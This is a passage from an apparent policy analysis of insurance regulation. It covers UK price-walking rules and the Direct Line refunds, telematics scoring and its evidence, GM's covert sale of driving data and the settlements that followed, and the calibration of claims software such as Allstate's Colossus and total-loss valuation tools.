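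The best-known breach was by Direct Line Group. The Irish News reported in September 2023 that the company would pay an estimated £30 million to customers it had overcharged at renewal. Direct Line blamed an error in how it had implemented the rule. Which?'s *Direct Line Group overcharged some car and home insurance customers* describes the company as the UK's second-biggest insurer, lists Direct Line, Churchill and Privilege as the affected brands, and says overcharging may have begun the day the rule took effect.

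The company agreed to what the FCA calls a voluntary requirement, a formal commitment to review past renewals, find everyone it had overcharged and compensate them. It was the first such agreement under the pricing rules. Customers didn't have to claim their refunds, and the company could calculate each overcharge from its own new-customer price. Compensation was much quicker and simpler than in the Allstate case in California, where customers waited almost nine years for a settlement.

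The FCA has since removed some of the checks that came with the rule, including the annual attestation, which its *Data Decommissioning (No 2) Instrument 2025* (2025) ended from August 1, 2025. The regulator said there were "more proportionate ways" to hold senior managers accountable, according to Insurance Age's *FCA looks at removing further unnecessary data reporting*. The attestation was only a firm's statement about itself, so its loss may matter little if the FCA still examines the underlying prices.

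The loss of data is more worrying. The FCA's *Data Decommissioning Instrument 2026* abolished the separate pricing returns for closed books, where insurers have the least reason to keep prices competitive, from April 1, 2026. The FCA had originally asked for them to check whether the closed-book rules were working. The main returns remain, and supervisors can still ask a particular firm for the separate figures, but they first need a reason to suspect that firm.

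*FCA cuts ‘red tape’ for insurers and brokers* (Araullo, 2025) reported that the FCA would also let insurers decide how often to review their products. According to a note by the law firm TLT (Wieckowski, Player and colleagues, 2025), the FCA might change the remaining pricing returns for the 2027 reporting period. If the FCA drops the breakdown by tenure, it will find it harder to notice any return of price walking.

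### The Irish ban and the European approach

Ireland banned price walking in car and home insurance from July 2022, but its cap is based on the first-renewal price instead of the new-customer price. Under the Central Bank of Ireland's Insurance Requirements Regulations, insurers can't charge a customer more at a second or later renewal than they would charge an equivalent customer at the first renewal. They can still offer discounts to new customers.

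In the earlier example, an Irish insurer could charge £528 in the first year and £656 at every renewal after that. People who switch every year therefore keep their discounts, and nobody faces a new loyalty increase each year. But loyal customers benefit less from competition than under the UK rule, because insurers compete mainly on the first-year price and the Irish ban does not tie renewal prices to it.

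In a 2023 supervisory statement on differential pricing, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates insurance supervision in the European Union, objected to repeated renewal increases aimed at customers who are unlikely to shop around. It told national supervisors to address these increases through insurers' existing duties to design and review products with customers' interests in mind, rather than setting a price benchmark. This approach can also address unfair pricing in the first year, which the UK price cap allows. But a supervisor has to show that a pricing practice treats customers unfairly, whereas the FCA can establish a breach by comparing two prices from the same insurer.

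## Judging a programme that monitors driving

Price walking relies on what an insurer knows about a customer's loyalty. Telematics, the recording of how, when and where someone drives, gives the insurer better information about risk. Prices should then move closer to expected claims, and careful drivers should pay less. But usually only the insurer that collects the data knows who they are, so it can pass on part of the saving and keep the rest.

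The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025) describes the programmes of 16 car insurers. The programmes covered 13% of those insurers' policies in 2023, up from 9.5% in 2021.

### From braking to a price

A phone app, a plug-in device or the car itself records signals such as speed, location, time of day, braking, cornering and phone use. The Maryland insurers also listed seat belts, turn signals, altitude and battery level. Software turns these signals into events, for example by counting a sudden drop in speed as a hard brake, and then into rates such as hard brakes per 100 miles. A model fitted to earlier drivers' claims can then give each rate a weight. Here is a simple version with invented weights:

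score = 100 − 2 × (hard brakes per 100 miles) − 0.5 × (% of miles driven late at night) − (minutes of phone use per hour)

A driver with 3 hard brakes, 10% of miles at night and 4 minutes of phone use scores 85. The insurer looks up the factor for that score in a table and multiplies the premium by it. If a score of 85 earns a factor of 0.93, a $685 premium falls to $637. A nurse with the same braking and phone use, but who drives 60% of miles at night because of travel to and from night shifts, scores 60. If that score carries a factor of 1.05, the same $685 premium rises to $719.

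Nine of the Maryland insurers score drivers from 0 to 100, with 100 the best, and four calculate a discount factor directly. All 16 said the process was fully automated. If only one driver in a household takes part, most insurers give the others a neutral score and average the results. Many keep a driver's score unchanged until the customer asks to be monitored again.

### Three effects to measure separately

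An insurer can truthfully say that its monitored drivers make fewer claims even if its programme has never prevented a crash, because safe drivers are more likely to join. An evaluator has to separate this selection from any improvement in how people drive after joining, and also measure how much of the resulting saving reaches the driver.

The best evidence on all three comes from Jin and Vasserman's *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021). They obtained records from an unnamed major US insurer on more than a million customers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016, and matched them with competitors' prices. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months. Those who agreed got an average of 4.6% off their first premium, and those who finished got a discount on later premiums that depended on their scores and averaged 7%. The insurer told them that it tracked mileage, night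 driving, high speed and harsh braking, but not how these would affect the discount.

Jin and Vasserman measured the change in driving by comparing drivers' claims while the device was in the car with the same drivers' claims over the following year. They subtracted the change among unmonitored customers to remove trends that affected everyone. Claims were 23% lower during the monitored period. The device recorded for an average of only 142 days in that period, so they estimate that a full six months of monitoring would make drivers about 30% safer.

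In the first six months, monitored drivers made 0.014 fewer claims each than unmonitored drivers with similar characteristics. Safer driving under monitoring accounted for 0.009 of that difference, or 64%. The rest came from selection, meaning that safer people chose to join.

The 30% figure describes volunteers, who may find it easier than others to change how they drive. Jin and Vasserman also used only customers who stayed for 18 months, which removed 46% of their data, and counted the 27% of participants who started but didn't finish as unmonitored. The economist Allan Collard-Wexler questioned both choices when he discussed an earlier version at a Federal Trade Commission conference (Collard-Wexler, 2019, *Discussion of “Buying Data from Consumers”*). Including everyone who started gave a larger effect, although people who quit because they couldn't improve could distort that estimate.

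Jin and Vasserman also found no clear evidence that drivers kept driving more safely after they returned the device, so a programme that monitors people once may make them safer only while it monitors them. Continuous monitoring could have a different effect, which this study can't measure.

The scores did help predict risk. After monitoring ended, the fifth of drivers with the best scores made 60% fewer claims than unmonitored customers, and the worst fifth made 40% more. But in the earlier version of the paper, Jin and Vasserman (2019) found that a score no longer predicted claims after three years. A regulator should therefore ask when a score expires, since an insurer that never updates it could keep charging someone more for driving habits that no longer predict claims.

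### How driver and insurer split a saving

Of the driver's $685 premium, $500 is for expected claims. If monitoring shows that expected claims are only $350, the risk-based price falls by $150 to $535, with the same expenses and profit. Competitors don't have the data, so they still quote $685. The insurer offers a 7% discount, the average in the study, and charges $637. The driver saves $48 a year and the insurer keeps the other $102.

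The insurer has little reason to offer a larger discount, because $637 is already the lowest quote this driver can get. Jin and Vasserman found that customers who had earned a discount were less sensitive to price at renewal than unmonitored customers. An insurer that shrinks the discount for this reason is setting prices by price elasticity, even though the score is based on data about risk. A regulator can check this discount against the insurer's claims data, as it can with any other discount.

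The insurer can reply that it has costs to recover, including about $35 to monitor each driver and whatever discount it gave for joining. But Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would need to expect a gain of $93 to accept monitoring, because of the loss of privacy or the effort involved. At $48 a year, the driver in the example would need about two years to make that up.

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme left consumers $11.60 a year better off on average, across all the drivers in their model, most of whom were unmonitored. The insurer's profit rose by $7.90 per driver, or 23.6%, and its competitors lost $6.20 per driver. The total gain was $13.30, and 64% of it came from safer driving during monitoring. These estimates assume that prices for unmonitored drivers stayed the same, as they did when this insurer introduced its programme.

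### Would sharing the data help drivers?

Jin and Vasserman predict from their model that forcing the insurer to share its data would backfire, even though competitors who saw the driver's score could offer a price close to $535. The insurer pays for the data in advance, through the discount for joining, and recovers the money from its higher margin at renewal. If competitors could take the safest drivers at that point, the insurer would have less reason to pay for the data.

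| | Actual prices | Most profitable prices | Data shared with competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for joining | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Share of all drivers monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Consumers' gain over actual prices, per driver per year | – | $4.70 | $2.20 |
| Insurer's profit, per driver per year | $46.50 | $61.20 | $49.30 |
| Competitors' profit, per driver per year | $149.20 | $138.20 | $147.10 |

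Sharing the insurer's data leaves consumers $2.50 worse off than if the insurer kept the data and charged the most profitable prices, but $2.20 better off than under the prices it actually charged. The prediction that sharing would harm consumers therefore applies only if the insurer would otherwise raise its discount for joining from 4.6% to about 22%. Jin and Vasserman think pressure from regulators and the insurer's own management had kept it from doing so.

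The result also depends on competitors having no monitoring programmes of their own. That was true until late 2016 in the three states Jin and Vasserman used for this part of the study, but by 2017 insurers with over 60% of the US market offered monitoring. They expect their conclusions to hold anyway, but an insurer that already runs a programme might give up less by sharing its data if it received its competitors' data in return.

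The model also assumes that competitors can change their renewal prices when they receive the data, but not when the insurer keeps it. It further assumes that they can use the shared data perfectly, although each insurer has its own scoring system and risk estimates. Jin and Vasserman suggest a compromise similar to a patent, in which the insurer has exclusive use of the data for a short time and must then share it.

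### Who saved and who paid more

Maryland's regulator asked insurers how scores had changed premiums at renewal in 2023. Of 263,703 policies in programmes that could change the price, the score lowered the premium for 31%, raised it for 24% and left it unchanged for 45%. Michael DeLong of the Consumer Federation of America concluded that most enrolled drivers had not saved money (DeLong, 2025, *Insurance Companies Claim Telematics Will Save You Money on Auto Insurance*).

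The survey doesn't quite show whether drivers saved money, because it counted changes at renewal. A saving is the difference between what a driver pays and what the same driver would pay without monitoring. Someone who kept a 10% discount from the previous year would count as unchanged, and someone whose discount fell from 15% to 10% could count as an increase. The regulator also notes that some people who enrolled in 2023 did not renew until 2024, which inflated the unchanged group, and that the survey left out drivers who had cancelled or left the programme. Still, roughly one policy in four had an increase, which is hard to reconcile with advertising that mentions only savings.

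The survey didn't record how large the changes were, but a Consumer Reports survey of telematics users found a median saving of $120 a year, with $145 for drivers under 45 and $93 for those aged 70 or over. A better test would use insurers' records to price each participating driver with and without the score, and report the difference by age, area and the hours they drive.

### Surcharges and people who refuse

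DeLong lists Allstate, GEICO, Liberty Mutual, Progressive and Travelers as insurers that raise premiums for poor scores. American Family, Farmers, Nationwide, State Farm and USAA say they only give discounts. A discount-only rule protects people who join without knowing how they will score, but it doesn't necessarily protect anyone else. An insurer could raise every price by 10% and give participants 9% off. They would pay about the same as before, and everyone else would pay 10% more.

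Competition currently limits how much an insurer can charge drivers for refusing monitoring. In Jin and Vasserman's model, the insurer's most profitable surcharge was only 2.7%, because these drivers could easily switch to another insurer. Competition would protect them less if every insurer charged more for refusing.

Maryland law bars insurers, with a few exceptions, from requiring participation in a monitoring programme as a condition of cover. California bill AB 311, the *Consumer Driving Data Protection Act of 2026*, would go further and bar insurers from penalizing or surcharging anyone who declines. Insurers could still offer discounts for taking part if the state's insurance commissioner approves.

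Such a ban can conflict with risk-based pricing. Suppose half of an insurer's drivers have expected claims of $400 and half $600, and the insurer can't tell them apart. If all the safer drivers join the programme, the remaining drivers cost $600 each, and the insurer can justify charging them $100 more than the old average of $500. The regulator has to decide whether that increase is fair or a penalty for wanting privacy.

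Drivers who change their minds about being monitored need protection too. In the study, drivers could leave without penalty during the first two months, but those who left later got the largest surcharge. AB 311 would let drivers withdraw at any time and require the insurer to stop collecting their data immediately.

### What the score may include

California has the strictest limits. Its regulations allow insurers to judge a driver's safety record only from the state's motor vehicle report, which lists traffic convictions and crashes that were mainly the driver's fault. According to AB 311, no other state still has this restriction. Insurers there may also price by mileage. Rules the state adopted in 2009 let them verify mileage with a device but prohibit them from collecting location data (Insurance Journal, 2009). The digital rights group EFF had warned that an earlier draft named only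 location and was otherwise vague enough to let a device record almost anything.

California's AB 311 would let drivers choose to have insurers rate them on their actual driving. By July 2026 the bill had passed the Assembly and was before a Senate committee. It needed a two-thirds vote. It would exclude audio and video recordings, biometric data and precise location outside a rated trip. A clean record would guarantee the state's good driver discount only for the first policy term under monitoring. After that, keeping the discount could depend on telematics data.

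California's insurance department opposes the bill, as do consumer and privacy advocates, according to CalMatters' *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data for potentially lower insurance rates* (2026). The department objects to prices based on "an unverified algorithm or artificial intelligence system predicting future driving". Ptolemus' *The biggest UBI regulation of the decade may arrive in California* (2026) quotes this statement and gives the industry's reply. The consultancy asks why a careful driver should pay the same as an aggressive one who hasn't crashed yet.

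The industry has the stronger argument, as long as someone checks the algorithm. A conviction is also only a predictor of future claims, and whether a driver gets one depends on where the police patrol. AB 311 cites a 2022 study by William Cai and colleagues, who found that neighbourhoods with more non-white residents had more speeding stops, after allowing for differences in actual speeding.

Night driving is a harder case. If late trips lead to more claims, US rating law allows an insurer to charge the nurse in the example more. But the nurse can't respond by driving more safely, so the higher price does nothing to prevent crashes. Insurers usually answer that nobody has to join, but that helps only if drivers who refuse don't pay much more. A regulator could remove time of day from the score, but then other drivers would pay for the extra claims. Maryland's survey didn't cover occupations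 or working hours, so it doesn't show how often drivers are charged more because they work at night.

### Explaining, correcting and reusing the data

All 16 Maryland insurers said they told customers what they collected, but the state has no standard for how clear that disclosure must be. The nurse couldn't learn from a list of signals that night driving had caused the increase. To make a score useful, an insurer would have to show how much each behaviour had added to the price. Maryland insurers must generally send written notice at least 45 days before a premium increase. Fourteen of the 16 said they sent this notice when a score raised the price, and the regulator is following up with the other two.

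Apps also make mistakes, for example by recording a passenger as the driver. Most of the Maryland insurers let customers correct a trip, often within only a few days. AB 311 would require an appeals process, with disputes over phone-recorded trips settled in the customer's favour. An insurer could return a customer to conventional pricing for repeatedly making fraudulent corrections.

Consumer groups also worry that insurers will use the data for other purposes. DeLong warns that Maryland doesn't stop them from using it to contest claims or market other products, or from selling it to other companies. Eleven of the 16 insurers use an outside company to collect the data. The insurers told the regulator about encryption, restricted access and contracts with these companies, which protect the data from outsiders but don't limit what the insurer does with it. AB 311 would ban selling the data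 or using it in marketing, and would allow its use in claims only with the driver's permission.

The bill would also require insurers to delete the data once they had set the rating, and in any case within six months. Many Maryland insurers keep it for 5 to 25 years. Early deletion protects privacy, but it could leave a driver with no evidence to challenge a score and an examiner with no way to recalculate it. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring insurers to give drivers a copy of their trip records before deleting them, and to keep an anonymous sample for audits.

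## Restricting the supply of driving data

An insurer can base a customer's premium on driving data bought from a company that already collects it, such as a carmaker, instead of running its own monitoring programme. The driver may not know the data was sold. Since 2024, American enforcement agencies have used privacy and consumer protection law against one such supplier, General Motors (GM).

### From the car to the premium

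Many GM cars come with OnStar, a connected service that gives directions and can summon an ambulance after a crash. In 2015 GM added a feature, Smart Driver, which it promoted as a way to drive more safely. State attorneys general later filed complaints about the feature, and GM settled them in October 2026 without admitting wrongdoing.

Most drivers signed up at a dealership while buying a car. A single process enrolled them in both OnStar and Smart Driver, and dealership employees earned bonuses for enrolling customers, according to *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026). New York's investigators found that employees sometimes accepted the terms for customers without their consent, according to *GM to pay $220 million over sale of drivers' data* (Fingerlakes1.com, 2026).

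The car then recorded hard braking, acceleration and cornering, high speeds, seat belt use, late-night driving and the time of each trip. From 2018 GM also collected the car's precise location every three seconds.

GM first sold driver data in 2015, to the data company Verisk Analytics, according to Constantin (2026) in *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data*. It signed a similar deal with LexisNexis Risk Solutions in 2019. GM had told drivers that it would share only anonymous data with insurers, through a separate, optional discount programme. The states allege that it instead sold identifiable data on everyone enrolled in Smart Driver, which they put at nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*.

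Verisk and LexisNexis turned the data into reports and ratings for insurers, and some insurers used these to set prices. Suppose the nurse in the earlier example never joined an insurer's programme but drives a GM car to and from night shifts. At renewal the insurer buys a report, sees the late trips and raises the premium from $685 to $719, but the renewal notice shows only the new price.

Insurers also used such reports to refuse cover, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. Cadillac owner Romeo Chicco claimed in a proposed class action that seven companies had turned him down, and he cited his LexisNexis driving report, according to Torquecafe. The FTC quotes another customer's complaint to GM: "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

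GM made a little over $20 million from selling the data to the two companies, or about $2 per driver if the states' count includes everyone whose data it sold. The nurse's increase would be $34 in one year.

### How this differs from a discount programme

Drivers who join an insurer's monitoring programme usually get a discount for joining, which they can weigh against the loss of privacy and the risk of a bad score. Smart Driver customers couldn't make that choice because they didn't know insurers would see the data. The prospect of a lower premium seems to make monitored drivers safer, but these customers didn't know their driving could affect their premiums, so they had no financial incentive to brake more gently.

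Covert collection probably also raises premiums for a larger share of drivers than voluntary collection does, because Smart Driver sent insurers data on both good and bad drivers, including people who would never have volunteered.

Mistakes are also harder to correct, because drivers can't challenge a record they don't know about. Checking didn't always help, because GM's app showed more than 370,000 enrolled drivers as not being in the programme. The states allege that GM later removed these drivers from the programme without explaining the error, and left brokers and insurers holding the data it had already sold.

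An insurer could reply that the data made its prices more accurate. If late-night driving does lead to more claims, $719 may be closer to the nurse's risk-based price than $685 was, and the increase would not be an overcharge by that standard. The agencies that pursued GM didn't need to settle this because they argued that GM had misled drivers about the data, much as ASIC argues that IAG's subsidiaries misled customers about loyalty discounts. Proving that a company misled people is easier than proving that a price is unfair, but it doesn't show whether the scores predicted claims well enough to justify the increases.

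### The cases against GM

The New York Times revealed the sales on March 11, 2024. GM stopped sharing data with the two companies that month and ended Smart Driver in April, according to California Insider's *General Motors to Pay California $12.75 Million Over Consumer Data Violations*. GM (2025) attributed the decision to "customer feedback". California's privacy agency had been investigating connected cars since 2023, but the sales had continued for about nine years before the Times exposed them.

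In January 2025 the FTC proposed an order that GM had agreed to, and finalised it in January 2026. The order bars GM for five years from giving drivers' location or behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, including LexisNexis and Verisk, which compile reports on individuals for businesses such as insurers and lenders.

For 20 years GM must also get a driver's express consent before it collects, uses or shares this data, except in cases such as sending a car's location to emergency services. The FTC requires GM to let drivers obtain their data, ask for its deletion and turn off precise location tracking if the car's technology allows it.

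Drivers received no money from the FTC case. When a member of the public asked for compensation, the FTC (2026) replied that the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* ruled it out. GM can face civil penalties if it breaks the order, but these would not compensate drivers for past premium increases.

GM then settled with California in May 2026, agreeing to pay $12.75 million in civil penalties, which go to public authorities. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) describes the case as the state's first to enforce data minimization, a rule that limits how long companies keep personal data and what they use it for. GM had kept driving data long after it was needed to run OnStar, then sold it for a different purpose. Its privacy policy had said it did not sell driving or location data.

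In the largest settlement, GM agreed on October 29, 2026, to pay $220 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia. Washington will get $12.3 million and New York about $12.1 million. Oregon, which led the case with Washington, will get more than $10.4 million (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM*). Maryland will get $7.33 million (Maryland Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors*).

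All of the $220 million goes to these governments, and drivers cannot claim a share (Richards, 2026, *GM, OnStar agree to $220M settlement over alleged sale of driver data*). Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that some drivers paid higher premiums because of the sales (quoted in Nguyen). To repay them, someone would have to identify them from insurers' records and work out what each would have paid without the report. Direct Line could calculate its British refunds much more easily because it had its own new-customer prices for comparison.

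The settlement is stricter about consent than the sign-up process at dealerships was. GM can't treat a pre-ticked box, silence or agreement to its general terms as consent, and it has to warn drivers if sharing the data could change what they pay for insurance. It must also train and oversee dealership staff and pay for outside reviews of its privacy practices. GM may email drivers to ask if it can keep their driving data from before January 16, 2025, but it must delete that data if they don't reply within 30 days. The settlement allows some exceptions, such as for safety and warranty needs. Most of these duties last until January 2046.

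Other cases against GM continue. Texas sued in 2024 and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, and Nebraska and Iowa have also sued. Any compensation for drivers would probably have to come from a private class action on behalf of about 16 million people. That case was still unsettled after California announced its settlement, according to OpenClassActions' *GM OnStar Data Privacy Lawsuits & $12.75M CA Settlement*.

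### The Texas case against Allstate and Arity

GM sold data to companies that supplied insurers. In January 2025, Texas accused an insurer of gathering the data itself, alleging that Allstate and its data subsidiary, Arity, had covertly collected location data from more than 45 million people across the country, according to Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data*.

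Texas said the companies had paid app makers millions of dollars to include Arity's tracking software. The apps included Life360, which families use to see each other's location, and GasBuddy, which finds cheap fuel. The software read the phone's location and motion sensors. Allstate allegedly used the data to decide whom to insure and sold it to other insurers, which raised some people's premiums and refused or dropped others.

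Data from a moving phone doesn't show who is driving, so someone who takes a taxi home every Friday night could look like a driver who brakes hard and travels late. Texas alleged that Allstate recognized this problem and began buying data from carmakers, including Toyota, Mazda and Jeep, to compensate. The carmakers' data would reduce the errors, but it would also give Allstate a second source of data that drivers might not know about.

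Allstate replied that Arity helps people get the most accurate price "after they consent in a simple and transparent way", and that the process complies fully with the law. An app's terms might support this defence if they disclosed that insurers would use the data. But people who let an app share their location with relatives or find a petrol station haven't obviously agreed to let insurers use it to set their premiums, and a more accurate price doesn't remove the need for consent.

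Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025) reports that Judge Vince Santini dismissed the case in a one-page order on April 10, 2025, because Allstate is neither based nor incorporated in Texas and Arity lacked a meaningful presence there. He ruled only on where Texas could sue, so the dismissal doesn't establish that the collection was lawful.

Relying on a state's privacy law to control a national data business has a weakness. A state insurance regulator is in a stronger position because insurers need the regulator's permission to sell policies in the state, wherever their parent companies are based. But the regulator can use that power over driving data only if state law restricts how insurers obtain the data or use it to set prices.

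### Restricting the seller or the insurer

Press exposure led GM to stop selling driving data ten months before the FTC proposed its order. The settlements therefore matter mainly because they make it harder for GM to start again and more expensive for other carmakers to sell such data. GM's payments to the states, including California, come to $232.75 million, nearly 12 times what it made from the two brokers. A carmaker that anticipated the same revenue and penalties would expect to lose money unless it thought its chance of getting caught was below about 9%.

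The insurers that used the data paid nothing under these settlements, and they can still buy similar data elsewhere, such as from another carmaker or an app company. After the FTC proposed its order, Michigan's insurance department said insurers there "are not prohibited from using third-party data in ratemaking models", according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years*. The department added that it was working with other regulators to strengthen oversight of telematics.

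GM sold data on hundreds of thousands of Californians between 2020 and 2024, in violation of the state's privacy law. The state's investigation found that their premiums had not risen as a result, probably because California bars insurers from using driving data to set rates, which protected drivers even while the sales were secret. The ban also prevents careful drivers from earning a discount for how they drive, which AB 311 would change.

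Trade groups for insurers and data companies thought the FTC had gone too far even in restricting the seller. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban, warning of harm to consumers, "limits on competition for usage-based insurance programs" and a burden on smaller insurers. The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents consumer reporting agencies, made the same request. It argued that the ban would override the states' authority over insurance and deprive people of their rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets them see the file a reporting agency holds on them and dispute errors.

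The FTC answered that the ban was appropriate because GM had misled drivers about who would use their data and for what. Drivers who want a discount can still send their data directly to their insurer through a phone app or a device in the car.

That answer deals with drivers' discounts better than with competition. A small insurer may not be able to afford its own monitoring programme, and if only a driver's current insurer has the data, competitors can't use it to offer a careful driver a lower price. But the ban's effect on competition is likely to be small, because it covers only GM and lasts five years, after which GM may supply the agencies again with each driver's express consent. The right to see and correct a report is also less useful to people who don't know the report exists.

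The orders do less about data that GM already sold. GM must ask the companies that received the data to delete it, and the FTC bars GM from sharing more data with any company that doesn't confirm receiving the request. But a company can confirm receipt without deleting anything, and the FTC's order binds only GM and its subsidiaries. An insurer that already raised a premium because of a report doesn't have to recalculate the premium.

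Insurance regulators could close much of this gap by requiring insurers to prove that a driver agreed to the use of purchased data in pricing. Insurers would then have to check their suppliers' consent forms before using the data. An examiner could check compliance by obtaining LexisNexis and Verisk reports for a sample of customers, with their permission, and asking the insurer to price each policy with and without the driving data. Any difference in price for a customer who never agreed would be a breach, even if the data were accurate.

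## Checking software that values injury and car claims

Claims software helps decide how much an insurer pays a customer, or someone the customer injured, after a crash. Car insurers commonly use one kind to estimate what an injury is worth and another to value a total loss, a vehicle the insurer pays for instead of repairing.

About 23.5% of US car insurance claims in the first half of 2026 were total losses, according to Claims Journal's *Auto Insurance Total Loss Frequency Climbs, More Drivers Paying for Repairs* (2026). Jergler (2026) reported in *Bodily Injury Is Now A Big Share of Auto Claims Payouts* that injury payouts had passed vehicle damage payouts for the first time.

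The right payment for an injury or a wrecked car is hard to observe. A broken wrist has no market price, and the car no longer exists in the condition the insurer has to value. An examiner therefore needs evidence from outside the software to tell whether its values are too low.

### How Colossus values an injury

Allstate adopted Colossus, a program licensed from Computer Sciences Corporation, in the mid-1990s. An agreement between Allstate and state regulators, attached to the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010), describes how it worked:

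1. An adjuster, the employee who handles the claim, enters details of the injury, treatment and prognosis. The program has about 600 injury profiles and points out inconsistencies.
2. About 10,000 rules convert these details into severity points, from zero to hundreds of thousands for the gravest injuries.
3. A curve converts the points into a dollar range for general damages, which compensate for harm such as pain and suffering.
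4. The program adds medical bills and lost wages, then makes deductions, for example if the claimant was partly to blame for the crash. The adjuster enters all of these figures by hand.

An experienced colleague then reviews the file and sets a range for the adjuster to negotiate within.

Severity points have no dollar value until the insurer assigns one through tuning, which fits a curve to its recent settlements. Allstate did this every 12 to 18 months, and by 2010 it had 119 tuning regions with separate curves.

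The choice of past settlements can therefore change every later offer. Suppose five people had injuries with the same number of points and received $8,000, $9,000, $10,000, $11,000 and $22,000 in general damages. The average is $12,000. If the insurer leaves out the $22,000 payment, the average falls to $9,500, and the recommendation for the next person with the same injury falls by 21%. The real curve covers many levels of severity and produces a range, but leaving out high payments lowers it too.

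The lower figure can then sustain itself, because if adjusters settle the next five claims for about $9,500 each, those payments become the data for the next tuning. Allstate's main check was the payment rate, the total it paid divided by the total that Colossus recommended. It aimed for a rate close to 1.00 and generally adjusted the curve if the rate fell below 0.98 or rose above 1.02. In the example the rate would be 1.00 despite the lower figure, because the check compares Allstate's payments only with its own recommendations.

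A claimant who refused $9,500 and won $22,000 in court could push Colossus's recommendations back up. But under the procedure in the 2010 agreement, Allstate reviews any payment at least 50% above or below the recommendation. It may remove the payment from the data only if something Colossus doesn't consider, such as a witness's credibility, significantly influenced the amount. The rule is sensible, but it's often hard to tell whether a jury awarded more because it was angry at the driver or because it thought the injury was worth more.

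The procedure also removes some low payments, including those that don't exceed the claimant's medical bills and other expenses. It removes some high payments too, including those that reach the policy limit. Leaving out payments at the limit can bias the curve downward, because the injuries may have been worth more than the insurer paid. The net effect of these exclusions depends on the claims, so an examiner has to fit the curve with and without the exclusions.

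### What regulators examined at Allstate

Regulators from Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York began a joint examination of Allstate in March 2009. Steve Nachman, a New York official, said a "cottage industry" of lawsuits and accusations about Colossus prompted the examination, according to Claims Advisor. He told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that the program had been a "black box to regulators".

In more than 8,500 hours of work, the examiners reviewed over a million pages of documents, interviewed more than 40 current and former claims employees, and obtained electronic data on nearly two million injury claims. They also learned that Allstate had redesigned its claims process in the 1990s, with the consulting firm McKinsey, because its injury payments had been rising faster than inflation, medical prices and the rest of the industry's payments. Allstate evaluated Colossus separately at around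 the same time. An insurer can slow the growth of its payments by rejecting inflated claims or by paying too little on valid ones, and this history doesn't show which Allstate intended.

The regulators "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims". They also found no evidence of impropriety in any particular choice of claims or tuning, although they wanted managers to supervise the process more closely. New York's insurance department was more critical and said there had been "too much subjectivity" in choosing past claims, according to ProgramBusiness. Automotive Fleet reported that Allstate had tuned the software inconsistently across its regions.

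The finding on underpayment is weaker than it sounds because the regulators decided not to do a planned review of individual claim files. The agreement contains no finding on whether Allstate paid any particular claim correctly. Electronic data could show how closely payments followed the software's recommendations, but judging whether a payment or recommendation was fair to the injured person would usually require medical records and other evidence from the file.

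The regulators found that Allstate settled more than 90% of Colossus claims within its negotiating range. This doesn't show that the payments were fair, since Allstate set that range itself after seeing the program's recommendation.

Claims Journal (2010) reported that Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states and admitted no wrongdoing. New York received $1.2 million, according to the New York State Insurance Department's *Allstate Agrees to $10 Million Regulatory Settlement over Bodily Injury Claims* (2010). The money was mainly for training examiners to monitor claims software, and none of it went to claimants. It came to about $5 for each claim in the data.

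Allstate also had to follow written tuning rules, audit its own compliance and tell claimants that it might use Colossus. It couldn't require staff to settle solely on the program's figure or reward them for settling above or below it. These changes made the process more orderly but gave claimants limited protection. The standard letter didn't include the program's recommendation, so a claimant couldn't challenge it. Head office had to recheck only a tenth of the claims that staff removed from the tuning data. The regulators agreed to keep the examination materials confidential, so outsiders couldn't repeat the analysis. The agreement with Allstate expired at the end of 2015.

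### How software values a wrecked car

After a total loss, a US car policy usually pays the vehicle's actual cash value, which is roughly its market value just before the crash. Insurers often buy an estimate from a specialist company such as CCC or Mitchell. That company's software finds similar cars for sale nearby, averages their prices and makes adjustments.

*Lewis v. Government Employees Insurance Company* (2024), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, explains CCC's method using a real claim. Sherry and David Lewis insured a Volkswagen Jetta with GEICO, and CCC found three comparable cars priced at $17,325, $18,879 and $17,770. It subtracted $1,006 from each, assuming that privately owned cars are in worse condition than dealership cars. It then added $886 because parts of the Lewises' car were in better condition than average. After also adjusting for mileage,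 it valued the car at $17,058.

Mitchell's software makes a different deduction, called a projected sold adjustment. Dealers often accept less than they ask, so Mitchell reduces the advertised prices of cars that haven't sold yet, except at dealerships that don't negotiate. The reduction averaged 6.7%, according to the Third Circuit's *Drummond v. Progressive Specialty Insurance Co* (2025). In Pennsylvania, the insurer Progressive averages Mitchell's figure with one from a published price guide, then adjusts the result for the condition of the customer's car.

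If comparable cars cost an average of $15,000 and the software takes off 4% for negotiation, the owner gets $14,400, which is $600 less. Across 100,000 payments, the same deduction would save insurers $60 million. If the insurer averages the result with a guide price of $15,000, as Progressive's method would, the owner loses $300 and insurers save $30 million.

The deduction is correct if buyers pay 4% less than the advertised price. Owners who sued Progressive argued that they don't, because online shoppers can compare prices and go to dealers who advertise realistic ones. Comparing advertised and final prices for the same cars could settle this, but only if the sample is complete. If ten cars are advertised at $15,000, and five sell for the full price and five for $13,800, the average discount is 4%. A company that left out the five full-price sales would calculate 8% and deduct $1,200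 from each owner's payment. This is the same kind of error as leaving high settlements out of Colossus.

### Why owners struggle to sue together

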